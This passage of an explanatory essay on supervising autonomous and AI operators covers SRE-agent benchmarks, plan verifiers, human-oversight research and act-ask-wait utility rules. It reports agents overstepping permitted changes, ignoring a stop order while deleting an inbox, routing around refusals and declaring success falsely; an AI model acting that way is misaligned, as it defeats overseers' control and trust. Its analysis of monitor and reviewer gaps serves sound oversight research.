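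More worryingly, intervening sometimes left customers worse off than doing nothing. Tian and colleagues compared each run with one in which nobody intervened, measuring how much traffic met with errors or long delays. Four of the methods made this 24 to 51 percent worse with the model Kimi K2.5, but 6 to 23 percent better with GPT-5.6 Luna. Even the runbook made it 11 percent worse. An agent that explains incidents well can therefore still do harm once it has permission to act.

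### The price of handling unlisted faults

The case for language-model operators is that they can handle faults nobody listed, and Incident-Arena provides good evidence for this. Fu and colleagues planted new faults, blocked access to code-hosting sites where an agent might look up answers, and gave no repair instructions. Agents still worked out the full reference solution in 55 percent of trials, where a runbook without a matching rule would have done nothing. The runbook's second place in SRE-Marathon suggests that rules remain competitive when most faults belong to familiar types, but somebody has to write and update them.

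The drawback is that engineers can predict much less about what the operator will do. DB2's memory manager can only move memory among a few areas, so engineers can analyse every kind of step it may take, whereas an agent with a command line has a practically unlimited choice of actions. Trials in Incident-Arena averaged 68 steps, and an agent chooses each step after reading the result of the last, so engineers have no complete plan to check at the start. A successful test also does not guarantee that the next run will succeed. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the processor task three times with the same instructions, the agent succeeded twice and disabled the service once.

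A correct diagnosis does not guarantee a valid repair either. In R2Act, a 2026 benchmark summarised by Fu and colleagues, between 39.5 and 62 percent of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid recovery action. They also cite a test in which coding agents given incomplete instructions for operations work overstepped a boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of runs. Asking agents to explain themselves gives limited protection. On Cloud-OpsBench, a set of recorded failures, agents named the right cause with an accuracy of 0.76 but scored only 0.38 on whether the evidence supported their answer. An administrator who approves repairs by reading the explanation would therefore often approve a diagnosis that is correct but poorly supported.

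### A check between the plan and the action

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 leave the planning to the language model but have an ordinary program check the plan before it is applied to the system. The check is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer for the same plan and facts. Engineers can test it thoroughly, which they cannot do with the model.

*POLARIS* (Pandey, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that accepts or rejects each proposed action, and suggests three ways to build it. The simplest compares the action with fixed limits, such as a maximum of three servers. A more ambitious version monitors rules about sequences of events and could reject a plan that would make the system oscillate. The most demanding version checks the plan against a formal model of the system. The experiments used only the fixed limits, so the versions that might catch an unstable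 interaction remain untested.

POLARIS did reasonably well on a simulated website. With GPT-5 as its planner, it reached a total utility of 5,445. The two best conventional methods had reached 5,378 and 5,306 in an earlier study, so its advantage was about 1 percent. However, 6.2 percent of its responses were late, compared with 3.3 and 0.6 percent for the conventional methods. With either of two Gemini models, POLARIS scored below both methods. Pandey and colleagues removed other components, alone or in combination, to see what they contributed, but they never removed the verifier. The experiments therefore show that a system with a verifier can work, but they don't show that the verifier prevented any harm.

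SRE-Marathon also has a check of this kind, a layer that confines every system-changing action to permitted targets, limits how many changes an agent can make each time it wakes, and records forbidden operations. The layer rejected one of Claude Code's changes in the case described above. No agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as deleting the whole test environment. But with one of the two models, 35 percent of one agent's actions fell outside the services the incident affected, and the layer let them through because they broke none of its rules. Tian and colleagues did not run the agents without the layer, so its effect is unknown too.

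Other proposals would separate the powers further. *ARGUS* (2026), which describes a diagnostic assistant for Kubernetes, recommends treating the ability to propose commands as a separate function that people must explicitly authorise. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), which presents a design from IBM France, goes much further. One layer proposes an action, another decides whether to allow it, a third issues a signed authorisation, and an enforcement point verifies the authorisation before the action is carried out. The paper sets targets such as repairs in under a minute, but reports no measurements and says the targets still need testing.

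The failures in the experiments give some idea of what a check with fixed rules could achieve. The rules in this table are illustrations that the researchers did not test.

| What an agent did | Rule that would stop it | What the rule's author has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Cut a service's processor allowance until it could not run | A minimum allowance | How much the service needs |
| Edited a different service | Changes only to the service at fault | Which service is at fault |
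| Raised a connection limit too far | A maximum | What the database can support |
| Moved a maintenance job to another unsafe time | A list of unsafe times | When the job would interfere with other work |
| Declared success before the service recovered | None, because there is no change to block | Not applicable |

Limits on individual settings are easy to write and would have prevented some real damage. A rule about which service to change is harder to write because it requires the diagnosis that the agent was supposed to provide. In 448 of Incident-Arena's 1,948 failures, the agent changed something that the task did not permit, and a check against the task's list of permitted changes could have blocked those actions. But the people who wrote the list had planted the fault and knew the solution. In a real incident, nobody has such a list, and limits strict enough to block every wrong repair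 may also block the right one.

Timing is another problem. Goujon's guarantee holds only if the system executes exactly the action that the check approved. In the AWS outage, the slow Enactor did apply the plan it had checked, but the check was out of date by the time it finished. The same could happen with language-model operators, because the models take seconds or minutes to choose an action and other agents may be changing the same service in the meantime. Here too, the enforcement point would have to repeat its check as part of the change itself.

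## Proactive computing and supervision from above the loop

A program can check an agent's actions as fast as the agent takes them, but a person can't, and Tennenhouse built his research programme around that difference. He proposed replacing the human-centred computing that Licklider had described with human-supervised computing, in which machines act without waiting for the people who oversee them. He named three directions of research that would lead there: getting physical, getting real and getting out.

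### Getting physical, getting real, getting out

Getting physical means connecting networks of computers directly to their surroundings through sensors and actuators, whereas an office computer mostly holds what people have typed into it. In the sensor networks of the time, each sensor served a single application and did only what a higher-level system assigned. Tennenhouse wanted sensors that many users could share and that could sometimes reverse this hierarchy. A sensor that detected something interesting might send a small program into the network to redirect its neighbours, or even the servers that normally directed it. He also wanted these systems to keep records so that people could trace any conclusion back through every processing step to the original measurement. For example, a supervisor who reads "intruder at the north gate" could trace the warning to one faulty microphone.

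"Getting real" means responding faster than people can, as antilock brakes already did. The harder problem is feedback, since such a computer's actuators usually change what its sensors measure next. Engineers had developed control theory for feedback loops with a fixed delay, but the delay through a computer network varies. A short delay can be enough to make a stable loop unstable, so a varying one could push a system back and forth between stability and instability. Tennenhouse's suggested remedies included simulations that run ahead of the real system and predict how it will respond to a range of inputs.

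Tennenhouse wanted to move people out of the loop and into supervisory and policy-making roles because of the speed and number of the machines. In robotics, some remotely supervised vehicles needed more people than vehicles with a crew on board, which showed how easily the move could go wrong. DARPA was working towards having unmanned vehicles outnumber their supervisors. Tennenhouse thought it reasonable to plan for millions of software agents, which he called "knowbots", per user.

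He asked, but did not answer, how an interface should differ when someone uses it to supervise thousands of computers, and how people should deal with systems that respond faster than they do. He did not say what the supervisors would do, and he put delegation, safety and accountability outside the scope of his article.

### Safe limits and free choice inside them

Tennenhouse suggested reducing the supervision needed by having the control system guarantee only that the machine stays within broad bounds that engineers know to be safe. Statistical or rule-of-thumb methods would handle everything inside those bounds, even though engineers could say little about exactly how those methods would behave.

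Suppose a learning program runs the heaters and vents in a greenhouse, trying to use as little energy as possible, and the seedlings die above 40°C. A second, much simpler controller does nothing until the temperature reaches a threshold. It then switches off the heaters and opens the vents. The threshold has to be lower than 40°C because the vents take time to work:

threshold = limit − fastest possible rise × response time

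If the temperature can rise by at most 0.5 degrees a minute and the vents need four minutes, the threshold is 38°C. Below that, the learning program can experiment freely, and engineers don't have to prove anything about how it learns. They only have to get the limit, the fastest rise and the response time right, and make sure the sensor and vents work. If the sensor reads three degrees too low, the simple controller acts too late.

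The bounds guarantee only safety. A program that held the greenhouse at 37°C all summer would never trigger the second controller, but it might ruin the crop, so somebody still has to judge whether the system is doing its job well. The approach also works only when a sensor can measure the danger and there is a safe action to fall back on. An agent that answers customers' letters has no comparable sensor to detect a misleading promise. Tennenhouse described the idea in one sentence and reported no test of it, but the fixed limits in POLARIS, such as a maximum of three servers, follow the same principle.

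### The argument for moving people up

The case for human-supervised computing comes down to a short argument:

1. People are too slow and too few to take part in every action.
2. Supervising the machines keeps people in charge of them.
3. So people should move above the loop.

The first premise is clearly true of antilock brakes and of networks with thousands of processors per person, but not of every proactive system. An assistant that books four meetings a week can easily ask its owner about each one, and the owner loses little by answering.

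The second premise is much less secure. Want and colleagues describe a user who stays out of the loop as much as possible until a critical decision requires guidance. Supervision looks easy in their example of home heating, because residents notice a bad result without watching for it and judge comfort better than the machine does. The room also changes slowly, and a cold hour does little harm. A person responsible for a thousand software agents has none of these advantages. Want and colleagues concede that extending the example to more complex systems is "quite a challenge", because most decisions are not a choice between "too hot" and "too cold".

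The two premises also conflict. If people are too slow and too few to take part in every action, they can't check every action either. Moving them above the loop gives them authority over the machine, including the power to stop it, but they may still not notice when they should use it. Whether they do depends on what the system shows them, how much time they have, and how well people perform at this kind of work.

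### Which part of the work, and how much of it

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels of automation, which differ in how much supervision they leave to a person. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then tells the person. At level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the person.

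Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied such a scale separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. These nearly match the four steps of the MAPE-K loop. A system can be highly automated in some functions and not in others, as at IBM's predictive level, where a person still approves each change.

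Supervision from above the loop therefore covers a range of positions. A supervisor at level 6 can prevent an action, one at level 7 can only respond to it, and one at level 9 may never learn of it. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose levels mainly by how they affect human performance, and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its errors. They pointed out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

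The levels are more useful for describing a design than for predicting how well people will supervise it. In a reply to the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They accept that this leaves a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation, and want research to move from artificial tasks towards the problems of real operating environments.

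### The operator who has lost practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why supervision might fail. She considered industrial plants and aircraft in which automatic controls do the routine work and an operator deals with whatever goes wrong. The operator has to monitor the controls and take over from them, and automation makes both jobs harder.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate. In control theory terms, the novice uses the wrong gain (K) and doesn't allow for the delay. After months of watching a screen, a formerly experienced operator may perform like a novice. But operators usually take over because something is wrong, and they then need more skill than usual.

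The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way. Automatic control can make this worse by compensating for a developing fault, which hides the trend from the operator until the system can no longer compensate. She therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" instead of getting gradually worse.

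Monitoring is harder than it seems. She cites research showing that even highly motivated people can keep watching a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making the operator write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

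Bainbridge's most fundamental objection would apply even to an operator who never got tired. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The operator therefore cannot check in real time whether each decision is correct, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the decisions because human judgement was inadequate, that judgement is a poor standard for checking them. Bainbridge concludes that the person monitoring the computer has "an impossible task".

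This last argument is strongest for decisions that people cannot evaluate even afterwards, but many results are much easier to check than to produce. A data-centre operator may be unable to calculate the best allocation of a thousand servers but can see at once that the gold customers have only one. The argument about skill seems harder to answer, because people take over less often as automation improves. Bainbridge observes that the most successful systems may therefore need the most operator training. She suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on simulators. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wants simulator training to teach general strategies.

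Her paper is short and reports no experiment, but later experience supports much of it. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a paper on supervising autonomous systems, summarises a review by Strauch, who found that aviation had become safer as people learned to deal with the ironies, although they had not solved them. It also describes Endsley's "autonomy conundrum": the more a system does by itself, the less its operator knows about the situation and the harder it is to return to manual control. Aviation is an encouraging precedent, but it relies on expensive training and simulators, whereas few people who supervise a coding agent practise for its failures.

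### Work that looks finished

Recent experiments on people who supervise AI agents can measure failures that Bainbridge could only describe. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and contained an error that made a visible check fail in two more. In the other two, it contained a silent error, which broke a requirement but passed the check. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

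Participants corrected only 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 failures, they still rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers corrected 57 percent of the errors and beginners 17 percent, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Time spent was a more reliable sign of success than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code, so slower work did not necessarily cause the better results.

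A visible failure seems to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Across the whole experiment, participants caught about the same share of silent errors before and after a visible failure.

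These supervisors had some advantages over real ones. Four of their six tasks contained an error, so there was much more to find than in a system that rarely fails. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them which of their solutions had passed, and their success rate on silent errors rose from 28 to 51 percent. But they had less reason to care about the code than someone whose job depended on it. Success also ranged from 8 to 75 percent depending on the task, so 39 percent is not a general rate for human review.

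Checking code takes expertise, but people also let through actions they can understand without any. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, each described in plain language. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks. Participants worked under one of three arrangements.

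| Arrangement | Approval prompts per person | Total time on decisions | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| A model approves some actions and refers the rest to a person | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| A person sets standing rules: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% |

The model in the second arrangement referred all seven unrequested actions to a person, so every failure there happened because a person approved the action. The standing rules did worst, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions those rules sent back to them. Participants still felt highly in control under all three arrangements.

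Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Almost everyone allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight, which was outside the task but could be useful. Participants also had nothing to lose by letting a simulated assistant read a simulated bank account. The comparison with standing rules is weaker than the other two because Yan recruited some participants for that arrangement alone instead of assigning them at random. The experiment is good evidence that asking people for approval doesn't ensure they enforce a task's limits, but it doesn't show how often they would approve something they later regret.

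Reports from real use suggest similar problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. These reports can't show how often damage occurs, but they count against the possible objection that people in the experiments would have reviewed more carefully if the files were their own.

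*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on human oversight consists of conceptual arguments or controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. We can learn little from either about a professional who supervises the same agents every day for a year. Bainbridge's account suggests that such a person would gain knowledge of the agents but lose practice at the work itself.

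### A thousand agents and one working day

Even a perfect reviewer has limited time. Suppose a company runs a thousand agents, and each takes 20 consequential actions a day, such as sending a payment or changing a customer's record. Reviewing all 20,000 actions at one minute each would take 333 hours, the work of about 42 people on eight-hour days.

The number of reviewers depends heavily on the assumption that each review takes one minute. In Yan's experiment, participants who had to approve every action took about eight seconds per decision and let through 40 percent of the unrequested actions. At that speed, the company would need only six reviewers. If each review took 10.8 minutes, the average time for resolving a silent error in the coding study, it would need 450. Code takes longer to check than a payment, but a company could still appear to solve its staffing problem by making each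 review worse.

The obvious alternative is a filter that sends only suspicious actions to a person. If it flags 1 percent of the 20,000 daily actions, one person can review the 200 flagged actions in about 3.3 hours. If 20 of the 20,000 are harmful and the filter catches 90 percent of those, the reviewer receives 18 harmful actions mixed with 182 harmless ones, and two harmful actions go ahead each day without anyone seeing them.

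Those two are the only harmful actions to go ahead if the reviewer never makes a mistake. Otherwise:

harmful actions that go ahead = 20 × (1 − share the filter flags × share the reviewer stops)

| Filter flags | Reviewer stops | Harmful actions that go ahead each day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 90% | 3.8 |
| 90% | 54% | 10.3 |
| 99% | 54% | 9.3 |

The 54 percent figure comes from the part of Yan's experiment where a model chose what people saw. With a reviewer at that level, about half of the harmful actions go ahead, most of them with a person's approval. Improving the filter from 90 to 99 percent prevents only one more harmful action a day, whereas improving the reviewer from 54 to 90 percent prevents more than six. A company that wants safer agents may therefore gain more by giving reviewers better information and more time than by buying a better filter.

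Flagging more actions has limited benefit. If the filter flags 5 percent, it will probably catch more of the harmful ones, but reviewers will have 1,000 actions to examine each day, which takes almost 17 hours, and at most 20 of those actions will be harmful. The reviewers' task becomes more like watching the uneventful display that Bainbridge said nobody could watch for long.

The filter's accuracy is also hard to measure. The company learns about the two unseen actions only if someone complains or it checks a sample of the actions the filter passed. Suppose the reviewer spends another 3.3 hours a day checking 200 passed actions chosen at random. Two of the 19,800 are harmful, so the reviewer will come across one about every 50 days, and must still recognise it. By then the filter will have missed about 100.

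Harmful actions may not be spread evenly either. If the thousand agents all use the same language model, one misunderstanding could produce hundreds of similar errors in an hour. The repetition would make the problem easier to notice, unless the filter uses the same model and makes the same mistake.

Whoever controls the filter decides what the supervisor sees, and in commercial products that is often not the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the only alternative to approving actions by hand in these products is often an automated reviewer based on a language model, and that users may have little or no control over it. A person who is nominally above the loop can therefore end up seeing only the few decisions that someone else's software selects.

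### Four ways to supervise

There are four main ways to combine a person's authority with a machine's speed. With prior approval, the machine waits for a person's permission before acting. With a veto, the machine goes ahead unless someone objects within a set time. With later review, the machine acts at once and a person checks the action afterwards. With fixed limits, people define in advance what the machine may do, and software enforces those limits.

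| Arrangement | What happens if nobody is paying attention | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The action waits | Slow, irreversible actions, if there are few of them |
| Veto within a time limit | The action goes ahead | Slow actions that people can reverse, at least at some cost |
| Review afterwards | The action stands | Fast, reversible actions |
| Fixed limits | The machine acts, but only within the limits | Fast actions, especially irreversible ones |

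The second column matters most when there is too much to review. A person who spends a minute on each action can review 480 in an eight-hour day. If a thousand agents need prior approval for 20,000 actions that day, 19,520 are still waiting in the evening. The delay holds up the company's work, but it prevents actions that nobody has checked. If the person has only a veto, silence counts as consent, so the work continues and those 19,520 actions go ahead unreviewed.

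Prior approval is the best choice for deleting a customer's account or sending a large payment abroad, where an hour's delay does little harm and a mistake may be permanent. It works only while requests are rare. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, and suggests extra confirmation for actions that are hard to undo.

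Designers have tried to reduce the number of requests. Many products let a user click "always allow" to permanently approve a kind of action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) rates this the worst of the common approaches for long-term security, because every click adds to what the agent may do. Reviewers can also approve a whole plan instead of each step. If each of the thousand agents submitted one plan a day, reviewers would make 1,000 decisions a day instead of 20,000. But a plan is informative only if the agent follows it, and agents that repair services choose each step after seeing the result of the previous one.

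A veto suits actions that can wait, such as an email held in an outbox for ten minutes or a meeting that an assistant will confirm at noon. Someone has to be available to object, so a ten-minute veto window at three in the morning is usually the same as no veto. For irreversible actions, silence is weak evidence of consent, and prior approval is safer unless waiting would itself cause irreversible harm.

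Reviewing an action afterwards works when a person can undo it before the damage spreads. If a system adjusts thousands of advertising bids an hour, people can inspect a sample the next day. Designers can also make more actions reversible. If a deleted file stays in a recycle bin for 30 days, a weekly review is soon enough. But undoing an action doesn't always undo its consequences. Engineers at AWS restored DynamoDB's missing records within three hours, but the outage lasted for almost twelve more. Reviewers also need to see how the agent reached its result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by looking at outputs alone, and that costly or irreversible actions call for supervision while the agent is working.

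Fast, irreversible actions leave no time for a person to intervene at any stage, so fixed limits have to constrain them. Bainbridge reached the same conclusion about physical plants. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut down automatically. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot be switched off safely, so they have to be stabilised. If a failure in one of these processes develops more slowly, a well-rehearsed manual response can gain time to think.

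Limits don't require anyone to supervise each action, but someone has to choose them well. With a limit of $50 per payment, a thousand agents that each make 20 payments a day could still spend $1 million a day, so the company also needs a limit on the total. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused an agent's requests several times, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the boundary. A rule that forbids one command may leave five other ways to delete the same file, so it is safer to restrict the effect than the command.

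The enforcement also has to be outside the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. She was above the loop in that she had set a policy, was watching and stepped in, but both the policy and the order to stop were only text for the agent to interpret. If the email service had refused deletions without a separate confirmation, her messages would have been safe even if she had not been watching.

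## Deciding whether to act before being asked

Limits and approvals control what a machine may do by itself, but they don't determine whether doing it would help. That is easy to judge for a thermostat, because the household has set a temperature and the room needs heat when it is colder than that. An assistant that reads its owner's email has no such setting. If a colleague writes "Could we talk on Thursday at three?", the owner may want the meeting in her calendar, may want to avoid it, or may have already agreed to a different time in person.

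### What anticipation needs

To act usefully on that email, the assistant needs a record of what its owner has been doing and what else is going on. It has to predict from this context what she will want, then judge whether to act, when to act and how far to go.

*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first two steps for phones, where the context is a stream of taps, swipes and typed words. Its software divides the stream into segments and labels each one with the purpose behind it, such as ordering a latte without ice through a delivery app. It then predicts the next purpose from the earlier ones, the time and a profile of the user. Training language models on 72,511 labelled purposes raised the prediction score by about 10 points. But only 90 people supplied real records, over two months in 2024, and language models generated additional users and behaviour, so the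 test partly measures how well one model predicts behaviour that another generated.

Correctly predicting what someone will do does not by itself justify doing it for her. Software may correctly predict that she will order a latte at eight, but she may still be annoyed if her phone buys one. Yan and colleagues avoid this by having the agent carry out a predicted purpose only after the user confirms it. Evidence can also justify only part of an action. In an example from *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a calendar entry for a trip leads an assistant to check what supplies the traveller needs and whether anyone has authorised the purchase. What it finds may justify a reminder but not a purchase.

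A system's intervention depth is how far it goes without confirmation. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths. A system can prepare, by gathering or organising material without showing it to the user or changing anything. It can suggest, by presenting its work for review, or execute, by acting without further confirmation. For the Thursday meeting, preparing could mean checking the calendar and drafting a reply, suggesting would mean showing the draft, and executing would mean sending it.

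### Act, ask or wait

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed that a system should act, ask or wait, whichever has the highest expected utility. He used this rule in LookOut, a program that worked with the Outlook email and calendar software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or make an appointment. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, offered to help, or filled in an appointment for her to correct and save. In one mode, an animated character made the offer aloud, then gestured apologetically and disappeared if nobody answered.

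Let p be the probability, given what the system has observed, that the user wants the action. Suppose the action is to put Thursday's meeting in her calendar, and the possible outcomes have these utilities:

| Option | She wants the action | She doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 1 |

Waiting still has some value if she wants the meeting in her calendar, because she can enter it herself. Asking is worth slightly less than acting if she wants it, and less than waiting if she doesn't, because either way she has to deal with a question. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives:

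acting = 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p

asking = 0.8 × p + 0.7 × (1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.1p

waiting = 0.4 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p

Waiting and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.6p = 0.7 + 0.1p, which gives p = 0.43. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.1p = p, which gives p = 0.78. The system should therefore wait when p is below 0.43, ask when it is between 0.43 and 0.78, and act when it is above 0.78. At p = 0.6, for example, asking is worth 0.76, waiting 0.64 and acting 0.60.

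The same calculation works for any step from a more cautious option to a bolder one:

threshold = loss if unwanted ÷ (loss if unwanted + gain if wanted)

If the system acts instead of asking, the user loses 0.7 when she didn't want the action and gains 0.2 when she did, so the threshold for acting is 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or 0.78 again. If the action is instead to accept the meeting in her name and email everyone invited, and an unwanted acceptance is worth −5, the loss rises to 5.7 and the threshold to 5.7 ÷ 5.9, or 0.97. At p = 0.9, the assistant should add the meeting to her calendar without asking, but ask before telling anyone else that she is coming.

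Horvitz puts utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The designer can fit the −5 to that scale by adding 5 to every value and dividing by 6, which leaves the thresholds unchanged. The unwanted acceptance is then worth 0, and every other outcome is worth between 0.9 and 1. Someone assigning these utilities by intuition would struggle to tell those other outcomes apart, although the threshold for acting depends on the differences between them.

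The values also change with circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and less when her screen has room for an extra window. If she is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold for acting falls.

Suppose the owner is busy, and the interruption lowers each value for asking by 0.2. Asking is then never the best option, and the system should act whenever p exceeds 0.625. At p = 0.7, it would ask an idle owner but act without asking a busy one. This is reasonable only if an unwanted action bothers the busy owner no more than it would at other times. If the value of an unwanted action also drops, from 0 to −0.5, waiting narrowly becomes the best option.

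A fourth option is to prepare. Suppose that quietly drafting a reply is worth 0.7 if the owner wants one and 0.95 if she doesn't, because it uses a little computing time. Preparing is then best from p = 0.14 to p = 0.71, where the system would have waited or asked under the three-option rule. A system that can prepare therefore has much less need to interrupt anyone on weak evidence. Horvitz similarly recommends doing less but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't determine the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week instead of guessing an hour.

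### Where the numbers come from

LookOut had default utilities, which users could change, or they could set the two thresholds directly. Setting thresholds is easier, but it involves the same value judgement in a less visible form. Setting the threshold for acting at 0.78 implies that, compared with asking, an unwanted action does three and a half times as much harm as a wanted one does good. Few people could say whether they agree with that ratio, just as administrators struggle to write utility functions for data centres.

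In *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents*, Kaur, Raju and colleagues (2026) suggest controls that might demand less of users. These include adjustable levels of proactivity, permission ladders, explanations of why the system is intervening now, and interruption budgets, which would limit how often it intervenes. They list these as research topics and report no tests of them.

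An interruption budget would work differently from a higher threshold. With the utilities in the first table, asking is most useful at p = 0.625, where acting and waiting are equally good and asking is worth 0.14 more than either. At p = 0.5, asking is worth only 0.05 more than waiting. An assistant that may ask three questions a day should therefore save them for the cases where acting and waiting are closest in expected utility, though it can't know which cases will come up later in the day.

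The other input, p, the estimated probability that the user wants the action, also has to be accurate. It is well calibrated if users want the action in about 80 percent of the cases that the system rates at 0.8. If they want it in only 60 percent of those cases, the system still acts, because 0.8 is above the threshold, but its average utility is 0.60, which is lower than if it had done nothing. Small errors matter more when an unwanted action has a utility of −5. A system that rates cases at 0.98 when the true figure is 0.90 will act and get an average utility of 0.40, whereas asking would have given 0.79.

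LookOut shows how such an error could arise. Horvitz initially trained its classifier, which estimates p, on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Few inboxes have such a high proportion. If only one message in twenty concerned a meeting, a rating of 0.8 that was accurate for the training messages would correspond to a true probability of about 0.17, unless the designers corrected for the difference. The paper doesn't mention a correction. LookOut kept learning from each user's mail, which should have reduced the problem, but the paper gives no figures for how often its guesses were right.

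Checking calibration takes a long time when the threshold is high. In a hundred actions, a system that is right 97 percent of the time makes about three mistakes and one that is right 95 percent of the time makes about five, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. An assistant that books four meetings a week needs almost six months to make a hundred bookings.

Even an accurate p may be the probability of the wrong thing. In LookOut, p was the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. That was adequate because LookOut at most filled in a form that the user still had to save, which Oh and colleagues would class as a suggestion. An assistant that sends the acceptance itself needs the probability that the user wants it to do so, which may be much lower.

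The rule also leaves out the option to wait today and decide tomorrow. Suppose p is 0.8 and another email will show by tomorrow whether the owner wants the meeting. If a day's delay does little harm, so that acting tomorrow is worth 0.95 when she wants it, waiting for the email is worth 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.96, compared with 0.80 for acting now and 0.78 for asking now. A system that applies the simple rule whenever it detects an opportunity to act will therefore tend to act too early.

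Horvitz dealt with a smaller version of this problem separately. He recorded how long several users spent on a message before opening the calendar, found that they took longer over longer messages, and had LookOut delay its offers accordingly. The delays lasted seconds and gave users time to read, but LookOut did not use them to gather new evidence.

### Assistants in use

ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI launched as a preview for Pro subscribers in September 2025, largely avoided these difficulties by only making suggestions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), Pulse did research each night based on the user's past conversations, stored memories and feedback, and presented the results as cards the next day. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025) reports that users got five to ten cards a day. Users could also turn on connections to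 Gmail and Google Calendar, which were off by default. With the calendar connected, Pulse might draft an agenda for a meeting or remind the user to buy a birthday present.

A wrong guess wasted only a few seconds of the user's time, so Pulse could reasonably guess on weak evidence. OpenAI acknowledged that Pulse might offer tips for a project the user had already finished. Each card disappeared after a day unless the user saved it or asked a follow-up question.

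By June 2026, a notice on OpenAI's help page for the product, *ChatGPT Pulse*, announced that the company was retiring Pulse within 14 days and moving its daily updates into scheduled tasks, which users set up by asking for them. The company said it had learned that proactive features are most useful when users can steer them. Similarly, many of the students who tested Pulse before its launch began to find it useful only once they had told it what they wanted to see. OpenAI published no usage figures with either statement, and it may have had other reasons for retiring Pulse.

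The change makes the product less proactive. A briefing requested for every morning is closer to the lamp timer, which also acts on a standing request. It still involves anticipation, because the software selects which of the user's emails and interests to include, but the user has already decided whether and when it appears.

OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, leaves more to its owner, who connects a language model to it. Oh and colleagues cite it as one of the tools that let anyone run an agent on their own device. They describe such an agent as always available and familiar with its user's context, so it can work between requests. Whether it works on the right things depends partly on the language model, and the main evidence on that comes from tests in simulated settings.

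### Too early and too far

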